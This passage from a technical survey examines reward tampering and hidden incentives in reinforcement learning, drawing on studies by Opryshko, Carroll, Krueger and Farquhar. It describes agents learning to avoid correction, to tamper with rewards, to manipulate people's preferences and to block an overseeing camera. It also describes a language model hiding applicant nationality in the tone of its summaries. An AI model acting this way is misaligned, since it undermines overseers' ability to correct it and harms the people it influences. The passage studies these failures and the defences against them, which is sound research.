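A counterfactual agent avoids part of this difficulty. It judges its actions by the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. If the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, that reward function favours diamonds. The agent needs a good causal model to predict what would have happened. It may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

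*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al.) says that methods using the current reward function must deal with inconsistency over time and give the agent no incentive to learn, while these alternatives require the agent to infer something it can't observe.

### Modification-considering value learning

Relabelling needs a reward function that the learner can run. In many systems the learner receives only the rewards themselves and can't tell which ones tampering produced. Opryshko and colleagues therefore train a model of the reward function on data that contain no tampering, then use it to decide which new experience the agent should learn from.

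Their method, modification-considering value learning, surrounds an ordinary off-policy learner. In the variant of rocks and diamonds with the switch, it works as follows:

1. The agent pushes a rock into the goal area after flipping the switch. It observes a reward of +10, but its reward model predicts about −1. The large difference triggers a check.
2. The program makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps. One copy's data include the new experience, and the other's do not.
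3. It simulates both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's present reward model and value estimates, which it holds fixed for the comparison.
4. The copy that learned from the +10 goes after rocks, which the present reward model penalizes. Because its score is lower, the program discards the experience and resets the environment.

If the copy with the new experience scores at least as well, the algorithm adds the experience to the training data. The comparison has the same structure as the change-considering objective, since it uses the present reward estimates to evaluate a policy that a changed learner would follow. But it applies only to learning updates, and the agent still chooses its actions with the ordinary learner's policy.

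Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. The unprotected learners exploited the flawed rewards, while the protected ones performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. The extra simulation made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

A simpler method, which removes the check and trains the agent only on rewards from a frozen copy of the initial model, did nearly as well. It matched the learner with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. This method resembles relabelling with a reward function that is never updated. It failed where the frozen model contained errors. In a gridworld where a supervisor is present only half the time, removing the check led the agent to exploit the supervisor's absence.

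The look-ahead in step 2 matters too, because a version that compared the policy before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent tampering. One update hardly changes the policy, and by the time the policy does change, the value estimates and reward model already favour the new behaviour.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the scores. For simulations of $n$ steps with an accurate model of the environment, they bound this error by

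$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q,$$

where $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward model and $\epsilon_Q$ the largest error in the value estimates. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 100$, $\epsilon_R = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_Q = 2$, the bound is about 1.4. The guarantee then covers only experiences that would cost more than 2.7 in return. In practice the method may do better, because both copies share the same scoring errors and these partly cancel.

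The method depends heavily on the initial data. In a gridworld about moving a box, 300 training steps in a safe version of the environment were enough for all ten runs, but without any such steps the method did no better than the unprotected learner. If the initial reward model is wrong, the method can entrench the mistake. An agent whose model favours rocks would tend to reject experience gathered after the user's correction, because learning from it would produce a policy that collects the diamond. The 2026 variant of rocks and diamonds doesn't test this, because its original reward function is the intended one.

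The method can also fail when the agent tampers with the reward function's input. In one gridworld, stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The method prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the simulations used a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

### When the reward function is a person's preferences

In many systems the reward comes from a person, whose preferences can change and whom the system can influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this with a dynamic-reward MDP. Its reward parameter $\theta_t$ represents everything about the person that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the state and $\theta_t$.

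When the reward function can change, no single function is given as the intended one. In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100 per step and would want the system never to do it, even if he became a believer. As a believer, he rates it at +100 and would want the system always to do it. No policy is best by both standards. Adding $\theta_t$ to the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, as in the derivation for Q-learning, but doesn't settle which version of Bob should judge the policy.

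A training method settles this implicitly. Carroll and colleagues compare three common approaches with objectives in their model:

- Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, so the person judges each step as they are at that step. This is the observed-reward objective under another name. Over three steps, influencing Bob earns $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, so it pays to make him a believer.
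- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often asks people to compare finished responses from a language model. The person judges after the response has had its effect. Under this objective, influencing Bob pays even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why such models flatter people.
- Reward modelling, on one interpretation, learns what the person wants at the start and then optimizes that. The system leaves the original Bob alone. But if Bob is a believer when it learns his preferences, it keeps him one, and if he later changes his mind, it tries to change it back.

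The third objective resembles that of the current-reward-function agents, but it uses the initial reward function throughout. A change-ignoring agent, by contrast, would follow Bob's new preferences once he changed his mind. Retraining the reward model periodically would have a similar effect, though Carroll and colleagues point out that if Bob were still a believer, he would confirm his present preferences.

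These resemblances depend on simplifying assumptions about each training method. The examples are also small and constructed, with no data from real people. They show that an objective can reward harmful influence, but not how often deployed systems learn it.

A system that judges everything by a person's initial preferences can still change those preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to become one, and keeps encouraging him even after he hates it and rates his life at −10 per step. This doesn't contradict the result for change-ignoring agents. Carroll and colleagues say there is an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, even as a side effect, and the change in Derek's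 preferences is a side effect of the life he wanted.

The privacy assumption is also likely to fail with people, because their preferences affect their behaviour. Suppose a language tutor is judged by a student's present wish to speak Spanish. If the tutor makes the student keener, the student will practise more and speak better Spanish. The diagram therefore has a path from the tutor's action through the student's preferences to the state and the reward, so even a change-ignoring tutor may have an instrumental goal to influence those preferences.

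Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably remove the agent's incentive to influence the reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for problems with two reward functions and a one-way change between them, influence is optimal under the real-time objective if the horizon is long enough and the average reward available after the change is higher than without it. A short horizon removes the incentive for influence that raises reward only after a delay, but it can encourage clickbait, which raises engagement now and reduces trust later.

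They compare eight objectives in all and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | What judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The preferences expected without the system | Gives up on helping people improve them |
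| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Misses long-term costs |
| Privileged reward | One function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every reachable reward function | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, ParetoUD, allows influence only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then selects a permitted policy that no other permitted policy improves on. For Bob, the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

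*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this model and extends the comparison to systems that learn from demonstrations. These systems favour the preferences people had when they gave the demonstrations. The paper argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. This question doesn't arise in rocks and diamonds because the model specifies the intended reward function from the start.

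## Effects carried by past data and outer selection loops

A designer who doesn't want an agent to influence its later rewards can set the discount factor to zero. The update's target then contains only the reward for the current action, and the matching influence diagram has no path from that action to any later reward. The agent may still learn to give up current reward for later reward, because an action's later effects can shape the policy through the training data or through a program that selects among trained agents.

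### A hidden previous action

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating always lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1, so an agent that maximizes only present reward should defect. The agent can't see its previous action, so its value table has one entry per action. With a discount factor of zero, each entry is the average reward the agent received when it took that action.

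Now suppose the agent repeats its last action 90% of the time while it collects data. In the long run it takes each action equally often, and 90% of its cooperations follow another cooperation. The averages are

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.9 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.4, \qquad \text{defect: } 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1.$$

The learner estimates that cooperating is better by 0.3, although its immediate effect on reward is −0.5. The difference of 0.8 arises because the previous action influences both the present action and the present reward. Averaging the rewards for each action doesn't separate this correlation from the effect of the present action. If the agent repeats its previous action with probability $\rho$, the average rewards for the two actions differ by $(2\rho - 1) - 0.5$, so cooperation looks better whenever $\rho$ is above 0.75.

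Making the previous action visible removes the effect. The table then has four entries:

| Previous action | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 1 |
| Defect | −0.5 | 0 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in both rows, no matter how often the agent repeats itself. The state now contains everything that affects the reward, as the convergence results for Q-learning require.

The same arithmetic applies to tampering, where "cooperating" could mean changing the reward function, which takes some effort now but raises the next reward. Hiding the reward parameters from the learner may then create the tampering incentive the designer wanted to remove.

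### A test for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that cause auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that they change the distribution of their own inputs. For example, a recommender can improve its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. An incentive to do this is hidden if the learner does not act on it.

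Their test for reinforcement learning uses the game above, with the previous action hidden and a discount factor of zero. They subtract a constant 0.5 from every reward, which doesn't affect any comparison, and the values below are given without this subtraction. The test checks whether an algorithm that is meant to ignore later rewards really does, so a learner passes if it mostly defects.

REINFORCE passes because, while its policy changes slowly, the agent draws each action almost independently of the previous one. The previous action's contribution to the reward therefore works like a baseline and averages out of the update. Only the 0.5 penalty for cooperating remains, and it pushes the policy towards defection.

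Q-learning passed in only 20 of 30 runs. In the other 10, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. These agents explored on a tenth of their steps and otherwise took the action with the higher average reward. While cooperation has the higher average, an occasional defection usually follows a cooperation and earns 1. This raises the average for defection until the agent switches to it. Each further defection then follows another defection and earns 0, so the average for defection falls and the agent switches back. The actions therefore come in streaks, which maintain the correlation that makes cooperation look good.

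In these ten runs, both averages stayed near 0.43. An average of 0.43 for cooperation means that 93% of cooperations followed another cooperation, and the same average for defection means that 43% of defections followed a cooperation. Since the agent must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, it must have cooperated about 86% of the time. This agrees with the 80–90% in the runs Krueger and colleagues plot.

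The result depends on unusual starting conditions. The researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of one defection that followed another, and started the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without such conditions, every agent learned to defect. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but the researchers have no proof that it lasts indefinitely.

### Selecting agents by their rewards

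An outer loop runs a learning algorithm, measures the results and uses them to decide which agents or settings to keep. In the game, a policy that cooperates with probability $p$ earns $p - 0.5p = 0.5p$ per step on average, which ranges from 0 for always defecting to 0.5 for always cooperating. An outer loop that selects agents by average reward therefore favours cooperation, even though the update inside it pushes each agent towards defection.

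In the diagram for this procedure, the agent's parameters affect its action, the action affects the next reward, and that reward affects which parameters survive. This path exists even though the update inside the loop uses a discount factor of zero.

Krueger and colleagues tested population-based training, a method that trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero. They almost never learned to cooperate without population-based training but often did with it, especially when the population was large and $T$ was small.

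The learners cooperated even with $T = 1$, when selection depended on the reward from a single step. That reward still depends partly on the previous action, and a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier. The paper begins a worked example with five agents that all cooperate and don't learn. One switches to defecting and earns 1, so selection copies it over another agent. At the next step, the original defector earns 0 and the copy earns 1. The paper predicts that this cycle will repeat, but under its own rules, both defectors earn 0 at the third step while the cooperators earn 0.5. Selection then starts to replace the defectors, and within a few more steps all five agents cooperate again.

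A single cooperator among defectors fares worse because it loses 0.5 before it receives any benefit, so selection removes it at once. With an interval of one step, this kind of selection can preserve cooperation but can't easily start it in a population that always defects.

To separate the effect of a longer time horizon from that of correlation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the sum of the last $T$ rewards. This produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1. Excluding reward carried over from the previous interval, always cooperating subtracts $0.5T$ from the total reward and adds $T - 1$, so it is a net gain when $T$ is greater than 2.

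The same pattern appeared in a prediction task, where the learner has to guess two random numbers with a mean of zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training led to guesses near zero, but population-based training often led to guesses above 0.5.

A larger experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that type, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Adding population-based training, with selection by accuracy, made the recommender learn faster. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. But among weak recommenders it caused less change than ordinary training, and it caused more only at accuracies above 60%. Because the feedback was built into the simulation,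 the experiment shows that selection can amplify these changes, but not how large the effect is on a real platform.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners rotate through copies of the environment, changing copies at every step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit goes to the learner that takes its place. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

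Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training in most settings. It also kept Q-learning from cooperating most of the time in any run, because the hidden previous action now belonged to another agent. However, ten learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping requires separate copies of the environment that don't influence one another, which a designer can create in a simulation but rarely in the real world. The copies also have to stay similar, but in the news simulation they diverged, so the best recommendation in one copy could be wrong in another. In that simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in users when population-based training was used, and it made learning harder when population-based training was not used.

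### Outdated values and replayed experience

Past data can also carry the effects of an earlier reward function. Suppose an action used to give a reward of 1 but gives −1 after a correction. With a discount factor of zero and a step size of 0.1, the agent's estimate of the action's value takes seven updates to fall below zero. If the agent never takes the action again, the old estimate stays.

Many deep-learning agents also store their experience and train on random samples of it. If 900 of the 1,000 stored records of the action date from before the correction, the average reward in the data is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The average becomes negative only once more than half of the records postdate the correction. Relabelling the stored rewards corrects the data, but the learner still has to update its estimates.

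Bootstrapping spreads outdated estimates to other states. For example, a state may have five actions, each worth 10 under the old reward function and 0 under the new one. After the agent tries one action and lowers that action's estimate, the maximum over all five is still 10. Q-learning keeps using this maximum to update the states that lead there until it has lowered all five estimates.

These delays can hide an incentive to avoid correction. Suppose an agent trains without being corrected, and the user later starts correcting it whenever it walks past. Its value estimates for the states beyond the user still reflect the old reward function, so at first it has no reason to take another route. If it then earns less reward in those states, their estimates fall, and bootstrapping lowers the estimated value of walking past the user. An agent that accepts its first few corrections may therefore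 learn to avoid later ones.

The same process rewards tampering. Suppose an agent tampers, takes one ordinary step and then receives a reward of 10 for its third action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of tampering is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. A one-step learner that updates only as it acts needs three such episodes to start raising its estimate of that value. A learner that replays its experience can raise the estimate from a single episode, so it may learn to favor tampering after doing it once by accident.

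*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the effect in a gridworld where an agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, but an agent that plans far enough ahead learns to do it because the later rewards increase the estimated value of blocking.

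The method trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its present action, and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later. In the influence diagram, this removes the agent's instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards. With this method, the agent pushed one box into the hole and left the camera alone.

The protection depends on where the overseer's judgement comes from. In another experiment, a language model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. Training each step separately prevented this, but the encoding returned when the researchers scored the summary by having a frozen copy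 of a model make the loan decision. Each update still covered only one step, but the reward for that step now depended on a later outcome.

### Outer loops in current practice

Population-based training is an unusually powerful outer loop because it copies parameters repeatedly during training, but simpler procedures can select for the same behaviour. One example is a search that changes only the learning rate and keeps the setting with the highest average reward. In the game, an agent that starts out cooperating half the time earns 0.25 per step, and it earns less as it learns to defect. The search therefore selects a learning rate so low that the agent hardly learns.

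Choosing the best saved version of a policy has a similar effect. Each update makes the agent defect more and earn less, so selection by average reward tends to return an early version that still cooperates. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that experiments already rely on such selection, often without analysing its consequences. It recommends choosing policies by their performance in separate validation runs, which approximates the best policy more reliably than taking the last one. But if the validation runs include the benefits of earlier cooperation, measuring performance more accurately also selects for cooperation more consistently.

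Other recent methods build more of the selection into training. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) chooses among several learners within a single run instead of searching over settings separately. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), an outer loop trains a program that proposes reward functions, based on the validation performance of the resulting policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code and revises it after seeing how the trained policies perform. In all three papers, the results of earlier training determine what happens next, but the papers focus on performance and do not examine whether selection restores incentives that the inner learner lacks.

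*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tests tampering with a reward selected by an outer search. An evolution strategy searched for extra rewards, for events such as picking up objects or opening doors, that would help an agent solve its tasks. With the selected reward, the agent's success rate averaged 0.829 over training on a task with a locked door. Metoyer then changed an action that had done nothing during the search so that it satisfied all the built-in drives at once, which gave the agent the extra reward with no further effort. When the agent was retrained with this action, its average success rate fell to 0.136. The action couldn't have affected any candidate's score during the search, so the search couldn't select against rewards that the agent could exploit through it. The experiment shows that selection for success on a task need not protect against tampering,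 but it doesn't show whether an outer loop can create a tampering incentive.

Repeated retraining can form an outer loop even if nobody intends to use reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a cycle of learning during a deployment, analysing the data afterwards and deploying again. With language models, users publish some of the outputs, and developers may train the next model on them. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that training only on outputs selected this way is a special case of REINFORCE with no baseline, where the return is 1 for a selected output and 0 for any other.

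Researchers had a small language model attempt 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains, used a program to select the valid solutions, and trained the next version on them. After five rounds, the number of solved problems had roughly tripled in two domains and quintupled in the third. So the outer loop can change behaviour substantially, but here a program checked every plan, and a model couldn't gain by influencing it. Users are easier to influence, and a wrong answer that convinces its reader may get published and enter the next training set. The diagram for retraining therefore has a path from the output through the user's judgement to the next model.

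Corrêa and colleagues also keep valid solutions from earlier versions, replacing one only when a later version solves the same problem better. If users' standards changed, the old examples would still reward the old behaviour, much like outdated records in a reinforcement learner's memory.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model in which developers copy only agents that complete a task in a sandbox. Selection then favours agents that always perform the task, whatever objectives their designers gave them, because it depends only on the agents' behaviour.

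An influence diagram for a trained agent therefore has to cover the whole procedure that produced its policy, including the update rule, the source of the data, any replay or retraining, and every comparison the designer used to choose settings or policies. For example, a designer could use context swapping within each of several populations and then keep the population with the highest average reward. Within a population, the benefit of cooperating goes to a competitor. But a population of cooperators earns 0.5 per step and a population of defectors earns 0, so selecting between populations restores the incentive to cooperate that context swapping removed.
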